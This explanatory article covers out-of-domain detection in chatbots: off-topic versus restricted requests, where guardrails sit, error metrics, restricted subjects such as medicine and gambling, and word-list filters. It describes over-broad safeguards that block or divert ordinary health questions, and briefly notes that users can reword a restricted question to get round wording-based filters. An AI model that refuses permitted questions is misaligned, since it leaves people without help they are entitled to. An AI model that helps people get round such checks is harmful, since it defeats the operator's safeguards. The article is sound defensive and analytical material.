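# Out-of-domain detection in chatbots

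## What it means for a request to be out of domain

Out-of-domain detection is the task of recognising that a user has asked a chatbot for something it should not answer. Most public chatbots have limits of some kind. A bank's assistant deals with accounts and cards, and a voice assistant made for small talk avoids medical and legal advice. Users can ask for anything, though, so some requests always fall outside these limits.

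Out-of-domain requests include off-topic requests, which fall outside a chatbot's job, and restricted requests, which concern subjects that are off limits because of the risk. For the bank's chatbot, "What is my balance?" is a routine request that falls within its job. "Write me a Python script" is off-topic because, although the request is harmless, the bot wasn't built to write programs. "Which shares should I buy?" is closer to the bot's subject, since the bank may well sell share-dealing accounts, but it is restricted. The bank forbids an answer because a bad tip can cost the customer money and land the bank in legal trouble.

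### Restricted, off-topic and merely unfamiliar

"Out-of-domain" can therefore mean that a request is on a forbidden list or that it is outside the bot's job. A detector built for one kind of request is poor at catching the other. A filter for risky subjects lets the request for a Python script through, and a classifier that tests whether a message concerns banking lets the shares question through because it is more or less about banking.

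A developer also needs different information to build each detector. A list of forbidden subjects is short and changes little from one bot to the next, so the developer can collect examples of each subject and train a recogniser that many bots share. Off-topic requests can't be listed, because they include everything outside the bot's job. The developer instead has to describe the job and compare each request with that description, and each bot needs its own description.

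Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, draw a similar distinction for language models. They separate "generic safety", which concerns help with hurting oneself or others, from "operational safety", which concerns accepting requests that fit a bot's purpose and refusing the rest. They believe a bot that answers a forbidden but harmless question is already outside its operator's control, and that this is a sign more serious safeguards may fail too. Whether or not they are right about that link, a stray share tip from the bank's bot is more serious than a stray Python script, because the tip may cost somebody their savings while the script only wastes some computing time.

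Machine-learning researchers use a similar term, "out-of-distribution", in a third sense, for text that is unlike the data a model learned from. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to a class that was absent from the training data. In a background shift, the classes stay the same but the style or source changes, as when a model trained to judge film reviews from IMDb is given book reviews from Goodreads. The words of praise are roughly the same, but much of the surrounding text is new. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) adopts the same distinction and defines a detector as a function that labels each input "in" or "out", without reference to risk.

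A request can be out of domain in one sense but not in another. A customer who asks for the balance in slang, with two typos and an emoji, has made an allowed request that may resemble nothing in the training data. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) lists misspellings, emojis and slang among the usual features of messages to company chatbots. The shares question is restricted, but it can look familiar if the training examples include questions about share accounts. Whether the request for a Python script is unusual depends on the model. It is strange for a small classifier trained only on bank questions, but very ordinary for a large language model whose training data cover much of the web.

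Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, argue that training on web-scale text has blurred the line between what is inside a model's data and what is outside. They instead use requests that suit the bot's assigned scope as the reference, whatever else the model may have learned, and test whether a new request fits.

### Socialbots, task bots and language models with a role

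How much each question matters depends on the kind of chatbot. A socialbot, which is built for open-ended social conversation, has no set task that a request could fall outside, so its designers worry mainly about restricted requests.

Socialbots got their largest public trial in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built them for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon announced the prize in September 2016 and opened fifteen socialbots to the public on 8 May 2017. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) reports that users who said "Alexa, let's chat" heard a short introduction and then talked to a randomly chosen socialbot, without learning which university had made it. At the end, Alexa asked them for a rating from one to five stars. By November 2017 users had spent more than 40,000 hours in these conversations. The goal was a coherent and engaging conversation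 of 20 minutes, but no socialbot reached it that year. The winner, the University of Washington's Sounding Board, averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds and 3.17 points out of 5 in the final, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019).

Amazon limited what socialbots could discuss from the start of its university competition. If a user brought up sex, for instance, the socialbot was supposed to suggest another topic. By the fifth round, described in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023), a socialbot had to pass a certification test on sensitive and inappropriate topics before its release to Alexa users. That round ended with a final in August 2023. The competition has since turned to secure programming under the name Nova AI Challenge, according to *CTU competes among the top ten universities*, an announcement from CIIRC, a Prague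 institute whose team had entered every edition.

A task bot has a defined job, such as answering a bank's customers. Its designer gives it a fixed set of intents, or things a user may want ("check my balance", "report a lost card"), and the bot sorts each message into one of them. A message that fits none is out-of-domain. If the bot fails to detect this, it picks the nearest intent and responds to that instead. Qian and colleagues work on an IBM platform that more than 10,000 business customers use to design such bots, where an out-of-domain request may go to a human agent. The businesses want these requests handed off quickly, but they do not want to pay staff to read messages the bot could have handled.

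Hakkani-Tür (2018), in *Introduction to Alexa Prize 2018 Proceedings*, points out that the boundaries of a task are often unclear to users, and that even people with a definite goal say things outside the task. Systems usually reply that they cannot handle the request yet, which she thinks is not what the user would want.

The newest kind of system starts from a language model that can already write Python and discuss shares. The operator restricts it with a system prompt, a set of instructions that say what the bot is for and what it must not do. Lei and colleagues wrote 21 of these, including one for a bank helper, each with a role, allowed and forbidden behaviours, and a fallback reply. They then tested the bots with exam questions from unrelated fields and found that the same instructions can restrict one model much more effectively than another. In English, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted 99.8%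 of the questions that belonged to its role and refused 95.1% of the unrelated ones. The smaller and older Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 99.9% and refused only 7.9%. Newer models have since overtaken both.

### One turn, and where a check can sit

Suppose a user sends the shares question to a system that has every kind of check. (If the user speaks it, speech recognition turns it into text first, sometimes wrongly.)

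A chatbot can check a request before doing anything else with it. In CASPR, a socialbot from the University of Texas at Dallas, the program that controlled the conversation began each turn by looking for sensitive content and returned a prepared reply if it found any. Remarks that merely strayed from the current topic went to a general-purpose reply generator, and the chat carried on (Basu, Wang and colleagues, *CASPR*, 2021). Task bots and language models can have such a check too. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) presents an assistant for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public archive. Before the assistant searches its documents, a short call to a language model labels the message on-topic or off-topic. Developers use the term "guardrail" for a separate program like this that checks what goes into or comes out of a chatbot and can block it.

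Rejecting a request at the outset saves the work of processing it, but the check has little information besides the user's words, which can be misleading. Basu and colleagues found that users were frustrated when their bot would not talk about James Bond because "bond" is a financial term.

If a request passes the checks made before it reaches the model, another check can run inside the model as it processes the text. A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer below. Shaheen and Mendelson translate the numbers at each layer into a handful of active features, many with a readable meaning such as "business acquisitions". Using only allowed texts, they record which features at one layer tend to occur with which features at the next. A new text gets a high out-of-domain score if its features combine in unusual ways from one layer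 to the next. The method needs access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

The chatbot can next check its draft reply, to catch problems that the request gave no sign of. A harmless request like "Tell me some news" can bring back an offensive story, so CASPR's news module picked a story at random, ran it through a filter for offensive content, and picked again if the story failed. In the fifth Alexa Prize round, Amazon gave all the teams a classifier for offensive content. According to Johnston and colleagues, its two most common uses were filtering what users said and what the bots were about to say. During the first competition, Amazon also monitored replies from outside the socialbots. Socialbots that produced something offensive went offline, and any that Amazon took offline stayed offline for at least six hours.

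Many socialbots draft several replies and then choose one, which allows another check before the bot responds. CASPR discarded sensitive candidates and ranked the rest, mostly by rules about which generator suited which topic. One of its generators held prepared answers to sensitive questions, so the bot could choose a polite refusal over ordinary replies. Ranking alone is a weak safeguard, however. The ranking model that Amazon offered in the fifth round estimated how likely a user was to rate a reply well, and it might rank a confident stock tip very highly.

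With a system prompt, the model can do part of the checking as it writes the answer. The protein archive's assistant uses this as a second check. The model is instructed to say when the retrieved documents do not answer the question and to refer the user to the support team.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Wherever the check sits, it can go wrong in two ways. A miss is an out-of-domain request that the bot answers as if it were allowed. A false alarm is an allowed request that the detector flags, as with James Bond. Imagine 1,000 messages to the bank's bot, of which 100 are out-of-domain:

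| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Allowed | 40 (false alarms) | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of out-of-domain requests that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are out-of-domain, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Precision depends heavily on how common out-of-domain requests are. If only 10 messages in 1,000 were out-of-domain, the same detector would flag 8 of them along with about 44 allowed ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 15%. Precision measured on a test set in which half the requests are out-of-domain is therefore a poor guide to precision on a live bot that receives few such requests.

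Most detectors produce a score, and the designer picks a threshold above which a request is flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-domain request scores higher than a randomly chosen allowed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 100 out-of-domain and 900 allowed messages in the table form 90,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.93 would mean that the out-of-domain message scores higher in 83,700 of them.

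That sounds better than it feels in use. The method that Qian and colleagues propose reached an average AUROC of just under 0.93 across their test sets. With the threshold set so that at least 95% of allowed requests got through, about 27% of the out-of-domain ones got through as well. (They call these "false positives", because they treat allowed requests as the positive class. Other researchers do the reverse, so the same phrase can mean a miss in one paper and a false alarm in the next.)

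### Near and far requests

Such an average also doesn't show which requests the detector misses. A request is near if it resembles the allowed ones in subject and wording, and far otherwise. For the bank, the shares question is near and the Python script is far. Both kinds can be restricted or off-topic. For example, a question about a painkiller's dose is far and restricted, while a question about a rival bank's opening hours is near and off-topic.

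Qian and colleagues give the example of a bot that sells mobile phones and recognizes "galaxy" as the name of a phone. A sentence about galaxies of gas and dust is far out of domain. "What is the latest model of galaxy s series?" is near out of domain, since it concerns phones but the designer didn't build the bot to answer it. A keyword search for "galaxy" would accept both sentences.

Near requests are generally harder to detect. Shaheen and Mendelson tested their detector on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. When trained on posts to online discussion groups, the detector distinguished those posts from film reviews and other far texts with an AUROC above 0.91 in every test. On near requests, the AUROC ranged from 0.98 for one category of news to 0.74 for a task bot's data set with 150 narrow intents. They attribute the low score to features too coarse to separate so many narrow intents.

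However, a detector can also catch near requests more often than far ones. Qian and colleagues also tried a classifier that treats "out-of-domain" as one more intent and learns it from examples. It caught 93% of near requests but only 33% of far ones, because nearly all the out-of-domain examples in its training data were near. Their own method caught 81% of near requests and 71% of far ones. A designer who supplies only borderline examples may end up with a bot that tries to answer completely irrelevant requests.

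Some near requests have no correct label. Shaheen and Mendelson trained their detector on business news and examined the technology stories it accepted most confidently. One reported a smaller quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway, and another reported higher profits at Intel. When the detector was trained on technology news instead, it accepted a business story about Microsoft's messaging software. Each of these counts as a miss under the labels, though many readers would agree with the detector's decision. The bank faces the same problem with "How did your share fund do last year?", which asks about one of its own products but is also what a person asks before deciding what to buy.

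## Medicine, law, finance and gambling as restricted subjects

The bank itself chose to forbid share tips, but a chatbot's operator must usually follow other parties' rules as well. The company that supplies the language model sets terms of use, a platform such as Alexa adds its own rules, and legislatures decide who may practise medicine or law. These parties have different concerns, so their lists of restricted subjects differ.

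### Who decides what is off limits

According to Basu and colleagues, Amazon required Alexa Prize socialbots to filter out offensive remarks and potentially sensitive ones related to alcohol, disability, finance, law, emergency, medicine, politics, psychology, religion, sex, society and violence. The list is very broad, since "society" alone could cover almost any conversation, but it doesn't include gambling. Amazon seems to have been concerned partly that a wrong answer about medicine, law or money could hurt the person who acted on it. Remarks about politics or religion are less likely to do that, but they can cause offence, and the socialbot was speaking through an Amazon device in somebody's home.

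In 2020, researchers at Facebook drew up a shorter list for their open-ended chatbots: drugs, politics, religion, medical advice, and relationships and dating. It leaves out law, finance and gambling, and includes medical advice where Amazon's list included medicine as a whole.

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) examines the bot's reply instead of the user's subject. Its taxonomy of faults, which comes with a data set called DiaSafety, includes "unauthorized expertise", in which a general chatbot offers suggestions or knowledge that should come from a qualified person. The paper mentions medicine and law, though its examples are mainly medical, and it exempts bots trained for the field in question.

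Under this definition, a reply can be good coming from a doctor and unsafe coming from a chatbot. The team took its examples of unsafe replies from a collection of online medical consultations, reasoning that a general chatbot should not give professional advice of that kind. A detector trained on such data learns to recognise medical advice but can't distinguish good advice from bad.

Llama Guard, a guardrail model that Meta publishes for other developers, has had a category called "specialized advice" since its second version. The category covers financial, medical and legal advice but not gambling.

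Of these companies and research teams, only OpenAI names gambling. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its services for "real money gambling", as did the previous version in the same words. This plainly rules out a chatbot that takes bets. It is less clear whether it also rules out one that explains a bookmaker's odds, since the policy restricts what people use the service for and doesn't list subjects that a bot may not discuss.

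Gambling may be missing from the other lists because it fits neither of the usual reasons for restricting a subject. It doesn't cause the same offence as religion or politics, and people don't need a professional qualification to give betting tips. A designer who copies one of these lists will have to add gambling by hand.

### Mention, information and advice

Banning a whole subject blocks far more than the requests that raise concern. A user can mention medicine in passing, ask for general medical information, or ask what to do about their own medical problem. Only the last is personal advice, which OpenAI calls "tailored" and which is the main concern of licensing rules.

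The table gives an example of each for the four subjects, along with a request on which reasonable designers could differ.

| Subject | Mention | Information | Personal advice | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | "My sister is a nurse." | "What is ibuprofen for?" | "I take blood thinners. Can I have ibuprofen for this headache?" | "How much ibuprofen can an adult take in a day?" |
| Law | "I watched a courtroom drama last night." | "What does a small claims court do?" | "My landlord kept my deposit. Should I sue?" | "Write to my landlord and ask for my deposit back." |
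| Finance | "My brother works at the stock exchange." | "What is an index fund?" | "I have £5,000. Which shares should I buy?" | "Should people pay off their credit cards before they start saving?" |
| Gambling | "My uncle won £50 on the horses." | "What do odds of 5 to 1 mean?" | "Which horse should I back this afternoon?" | "What's the best way to play a hand of blackjack?" |

The medical question about blood thinners needs a personal answer, because ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people who take them. The question about the daily limit can be answered for most adults with the general figure printed on the packet. But the person asking is probably about to take some, and that limit is too high for somebody with bad kidneys. A pharmacy's chatbot might quote the packet and list the exceptions, while a socialbot might do better to send the user to a pharmacist.

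In the legal example, a friend with no training could write a polite letter asking for the deposit. If the chatbot adds the relevant statute and threatens court action, the letter starts to look like a lawyer's work. The designer can't tell from the request which kind of letter the model will write, so checking the draft reply is more useful here than checking the request.

The credit card question has a general answer that is usually right, because cards tend to charge much more interest than savings accounts pay. But many people who ask it are thinking of their own card and will treat the answer as advice. Unlike a charity, the bank also earns money from customers who don't pay off their cards, which gives it another reason to be careful.

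Gambling is different because a correct answer can still harm the user. Blackjack has a mathematically best way to play each hand, and a chatbot could explain it without knowing anything about the user. The advice would reduce the player's losses per hand, but it would also encourage them to keep playing a game that loses them money on average. There is also no obvious professional to recommend instead, as there is for a question about a headache or a deposit.

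The user's situation can also change the right answer. "What do odds of 5 to 1 mean?" is a simple arithmetic question, and the answer is that a winning bet of £1 earns £5 and returns the stake. But if the user said ten minutes ago that they were trying to give up betting, a good answer would probably start by acknowledging that. A detector that reads only the latest message would miss the earlier remark.

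Researchers also disagree about whether to treat information differently from advice. CASPR's designers considered factual questions harmless, so their approach would allow the question about the daily limit. Sun and colleagues count medical knowledge as unsafe too. In one of their examples, a user asks whether pneumonia can cause blood in the urine, and the bot confirms it and adds that this is an immune reaction that may lead to death. The user asked only for information, but the reply could frighten or mislead someone. Chatbots of that period often made up facts, so it was reasonable to distrust their information as well as their advice. There is less reason to do so with today's models.

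A restriction based on a question's wording is also easy to get round. A user who can't get an answer to "Which shares should I buy?" can ask which shares people with £5,000 usually buy. The second question sounds like a request for information, but the user will still use the answer to decide what to buy.

### Evidence of harm

Researchers have studied medicine most closely. In an early experiment, reported in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues had 54 people in a laboratory ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems in their own words. In one task, participants played someone who wanted to know what to take for a headache, but was allergic to nuts, had asthma and was on a blood thinner. The participants then said what they would do, without actually taking anything.

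Participants using the assistants reached a decision in only 168 of 394 tasks. A doctor and a pharmacist judged that 49 of those decisions (29%) could have caused harm and that 27 (16%) could have caused death. In 7 of the 44 potentially harmful cases that the team analysed by type of error, the participant asked a complete and correct question, but the assistant gave a correct but incomplete answer and the participant acted on it.

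These percentages are higher than they would be in everyday use because the researchers deliberately wrote tasks in which a mistake would be dangerous and asked the judges to consider the worst possible outcome. In other studies of voice assistants, error rates varied widely by subject. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021) cites studies in which the assistants gave incorrect health information between 8% and 86% of the time.

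Language models know much more medicine than those assistants did, but people don't necessarily get good advice from them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group that could use whatever sources they normally would. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

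Given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models. On the question of what to do, the groups were about equal, and only 43% of answers were right.

Much of the trouble came from the conversations themselves. The researchers read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important facts. Small differences in wording could also change a model's advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

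The models in this trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and a current one may be better at asking for missing facts. Exam results would be weak evidence of this, however, because in the trial both medical exam scores and tests in which another language model played the patient were poor predictors of how well people did with the models' help.

Three lawsuits allege harm from ChatGPT's health advice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports an earlier case, in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries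 of the lung. A third suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, concerns advice on mental health treatment. These cases don't show how often such harm occurs, but the tapering schedule would be a clear example of tailored advice if the parents are right.

In law, chatbot use is better measured than chatbot performance. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies of court filings by people who represent themselves. Both found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of the filings, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT came out. AI-detection software makes mistakes, and the figure doesn't show whether the chatbot helped or hurt the person's case.

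Harm from financial advice is harder to measure than harm from medical advice. A doctor can judge within minutes whether a dose is dangerous. Whether a share tip makes money depends partly on luck, so the result doesn't reliably show whether the tip was reckless. A reviewer has to decide whether it suited the user's savings, debts and plans, which the user may never have mentioned.

For gambling, an important question is whether a chatbot still gives betting tips to a user who has disclosed a gambling problem. Part of the task is noticing the problem. In *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models*, Smith, Reiter and Peters (2023) trained a small language model on German gambling-forum posts that people had labelled using diagnostic criteria and common false beliefs about gambling. They report that the model reliably detects signs of problem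 gambling, even with few training examples.

Detection would be harder for a chatbot, because forum members write about their gambling at length and a request for a tip may be only one line. The chatbot would also have to act on what it detected. In a proper test, the user would disclose a gambling problem, talk about something else for a while and then ask which team to back on Saturday. The researchers could compare the answers with those given to users who had disclosed nothing, and vary the time between the disclosure and the question.

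### The decline of medical disclaimers

Many chatbots used to attach a warning to medical answers, such as "I am not a doctor". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that these warnings had almost disappeared. They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common health questions, three times each, and searched the answers for statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

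The starting point for comparison is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose use of disclaimers varied widely by topic. It included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can easily be dangerous. By 2025, two of the four models tested gave no disclaimers.

The team reports a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, still added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. A simple average across the four models is about 10%.

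The more important limitation is what the team counted. An answer that told the user to see a doctor, but did not admit that the model wasn't one, counted as having no disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted both. They gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers recommended seeing a professional. All four models also gave more urgent recommendations for more urgent cases. (GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from moderate to substantial.)

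The two results are compatible. By 2025 the models had mostly stopped including the disclaimer "I am not a doctor", but they still referred people with worrying symptoms to a doctor. The referral is probably more useful to the user. However, the question sets also differ, and Reis and colleagues did not include questions about drug interactions or test results, so the models may refer people less often on those topics.

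Later studies don't show a steady decline in disclaimers either. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions about back pain, but in only 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had found none in answers about mammograms from a late 2024 version of GPT-4o. These differences suggest that the rate depends heavily on the wording of the question and the version of the model, and that no single percentage applies to all chatbot answers.

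It is also unclear how much disclaimers protect users. A disclaimer would help most if it appeared when the answer was likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) tested this with ten invented eye emergencies. How often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case carried a disclaimer was almost unrelated to how often they were potentially harmful, so the disclaimers would have given users almost no help in deciding which answers to trust. Some users also ignore warnings, as happened in two of the harmful cases in the experiment by Bickmore and colleagues.

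### Usage policies and licensing laws

In October 2025 OpenAI published a single set of rules for all its products. The *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The betting platform Kalshi then posted that ChatGPT would no longer give health or legal advice. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air, No ChatGPT Health or Legal Information Ban* reports that this was false. OpenAI's Karan Singhal replied that the restriction was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

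The policy sets out what customers may do with ChatGPT, but it is easy to misread as a description of what ChatGPT will do. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice and that the wording was mainly an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. According to the note, the revisions also highlight that the output may be incorrect. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* similarly describes the terms as a way to shift responsibility to the user.

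The version in force since November 2026 is clearer about who must comply. It forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, again unless a professional is appropriately involved. The clause applies to a company that builds a symptom checker on OpenAI's models, but no longer seems to apply to somebody who asks ChatGPT about their own rash. The examples of legal and medical advice have gone, so the company must find out which advice needs a licence where its users live. The policy also forbids anyone to state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. OpenAI doesn't mention either change in its summary of the revision.

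Another clause bars customers from automating high-stakes actions in medicine, law, insurance or finance without human review. The 2025 version referred to "decisions", and the new one adds transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's interests. The bank's chatbot could therefore explain what an index fund is, but it might break the rule if it bought shares for someone without human review.

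A developer who agrees to the policy still has to write instructions or add a guardrail to keep the bot within it, because the policy itself doesn't make a model refuse anything. The policy also doesn't define "appropriate involvement", which could mean that a doctor approves every answer or that a doctor helped design the bot.

The law is less settled than the policies. Kalish describes an Illinois case that is one of the first over whether a chatbot's help with legal documents counts as practising law without a licence. The insurer Nippon Life says that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it. He reminded her that she had signed a release ruling this out. She then turned to ChatGPT, and Nippon is suing OpenAI over the result.

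Illinois has two laws that could apply. One dates from the mid-1800s and bars unlicensed persons from practising law. The other, from 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services to customers, and Kalish considers it the obvious fit for a company whose chatbot allegedly gives legal advice. Nippon sued under the older law, so even a clear ruling may leave open whether the 1917 law applies to chatbots. A court in another state could also reach a different conclusion under its own laws.

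Legislators have also begun to write rules specifically for AI. In August 2025 Illinois passed a law that prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may still use AI for office work such as scheduling. California's AB 3030 is milder. It requires clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about medical matters to say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. A chatbot designer operating in both states has to work out whether a conversation about stress counts as therapy, medical information or neither.

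### The dispute over unlicensed advice

Those who want tighter limits argue that people can't tell good advice from bad when a chatbot gives both in the same confident tone. Two participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues seem to have trusted a model because it seemed human-like to them, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A doctor or lawyer must pass exams, answers to a professional body and can lose the right to practise. A chatbot's user has no comparable protection and, if the terms of use succeed in shifting liability, may have nobody to sue. Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the case, though they don't ask for a ban.

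Opponents of a blanket ban point out that the people asking may lack access to a professional. Reis and colleagues cite a survey in which people without regular access to a doctor were especially likely to seek medical advice from chatbots. Kalish describes court filings by people who have no lawyer, at least for that case. A chatbot that tells these users to consult a professional may be recommending something they have already tried or could not afford.

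Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare the chatbot with a good doctor, which may make it look dangerous, or with no help at all, which may make it look valuable. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot were no better or worse than the control group at deciding what to do. This counts against the idea that chatbots are especially dangerous, but it also means that a person refused by one of those older chatbots would have lost little by searching the web. The same may not be true of current models, or of somebody who has to write a legal document, which a web search won't do for them.

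A ban can also cover much more than its designers intend. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had a safeguard that detected requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not design it to block health questions. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safeguard diverted 48.6% of 500 ordinary health questions entered during the model's first four days, including 32 of the 36 about cancer. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" went to the other model, while the same question about high blood pressure received a full answer.

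The safeguard did nearly the reverse of what a rule against personal advice would do. It diverted about half of the questions that asked what something was, but only 1 of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. Adiniaev and colleagues suggest that this may be because questions about treatment contain fewer disease names. Opus 4.8 may well have answered the diverted questions, but the study did not record whether it did. If the safeguard had blocked them instead, people would have lost a great deal of harmless information while still getting nearly all of the advice.

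Most designers can avoid choosing between a ban and no limits. A chatbot can explain what a small claims court does and how to apply, and then say that whether to sue depends on facts a lawyer or a free advice centre should look at. This helps somebody with no lawyer more than a refusal would, without making the decision for them. It works less well when the person needs more than general information, as with the woman on blood thinners who has a headache on a Sunday night. The safest useful reply is probably to tell her not to take ibuprofen until she has spoken to a pharmacist, which is personal advice.

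The argument about access hardly applies to gambling. Betting tips are free and easy to find, so a person who can't get one from a chatbot loses nothing important. But someone who wants to stop betting may find it hard to get help, and a filter that blocks the whole subject would turn them away too.

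## Word lists and topic classifiers

The two oldest ways for a chatbot to recognise subjects its designer has restricted are word lists, which flag any message that contains a forbidden word, and topic classifiers, which learn from examples how people talk about a subject. Today's guardrails developed from both. Neither method is well suited to detecting off-topic requests, because these can't be listed in advance.

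### Matching words

A word filter typically converts a message to lower case, strips punctuation and looks for each entry on its list. If "invest" is on the list, the filter flags "Should I invest in gold?" It misses "Is gold a good place for my savings?" unless "gold" or "savings" is also on the list.

The designer also has to choose between matching whole words and matching parts of words. With partial matching, the entry "bet" catches "bets" and "betting", but also "better" and "alphabet". Whole-word matching avoids this but needs an entry for every form of the word. *Denied words*, a chatbot vendor's help page, gives the example of "crypto", which matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography".

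*Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues at Amazon, 2018) reports a test of such a list on real conversations. The list contained about 800 swear words, insults and sexual terms, and was tested on 5,929 remarks from the Alexa Prize, of which human annotators had marked 1,517 as offensive. It had a precision of 99.4% but a recall of only 24.6%. It caught about 370 of the offensive remarks and missed more than 1,100, with only two or three false alarms. The misses included "why don't you get a life you sicko" and remarks that called somebody "the devil". The team could have added "devil" to the list, but found that such entries cause false alarms.

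The list has high precision because swear words are nearly always offensive, whatever the context. The vocabulary of medicine, law and finance consists largely of everyday words with a second meaning, such as "shot", "trial" and "interest", so a list of those words will flag many more harmless remarks.

A word list can be made less strict by treating its entries differently. Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) report in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* that the team behind a socialbot called Eve sorted its list into three groups: words that were blatantly offensive, words that merely tended to appear in offensive remarks, and words that might upset a particular user. The bot discussed subjects in the third group only with that user's permission.

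### Repairing a word list

CASPR's word list had to cover every subject that Amazon restricted, and it flagged far too much, including "James Bond". Most of the work that Basu and colleagues did on the filter was therefore to loosen it, and each change let some restricted requests through.

The designers went through recorded conversations and exempted harmless phrases by hand, including "oh my god", "Chinese food" and "share". With "share" exempt, a user can say "I want to share a story", but "Should I buy a share in Apple?" also gets through unless it contains another listed word. This method is also slow, because the designers find a phrase to exempt only after it has interrupted a conversation.

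CASPR treated each name as a single unit, so "bond" in "James Bond" no longer matched the list. It found names by comparing the message with collections of film titles, actors, books, songs and athletes from sites such as IMDb and Spotify. On an outside test set, it recognised 63% of film titles and 61% of actors, so many harmless names could still set off the filter.

Treating names as units causes misses when a name is also an ordinary expression. *Margin Call* is a film, but a margin call is also a broker's demand that a customer put up more money immediately. A filter that takes the phrase for a film title could let through "I got a margin call, what should I do?", which is an urgent financial question.

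The designers also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to distinguish factual questions from open-ended ones, and let all the factual ones through, whatever words they contained. The rule lets through the disputed question about the daily limit for ibuprofen, and even one about how much would kill someone, since that has a factual answer. This is probably the riskiest of the repairs because it switches the filter off for a large share of all questions, whereas exempting a phrase affects only the messages that contain it.

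### Classifiers that weigh words

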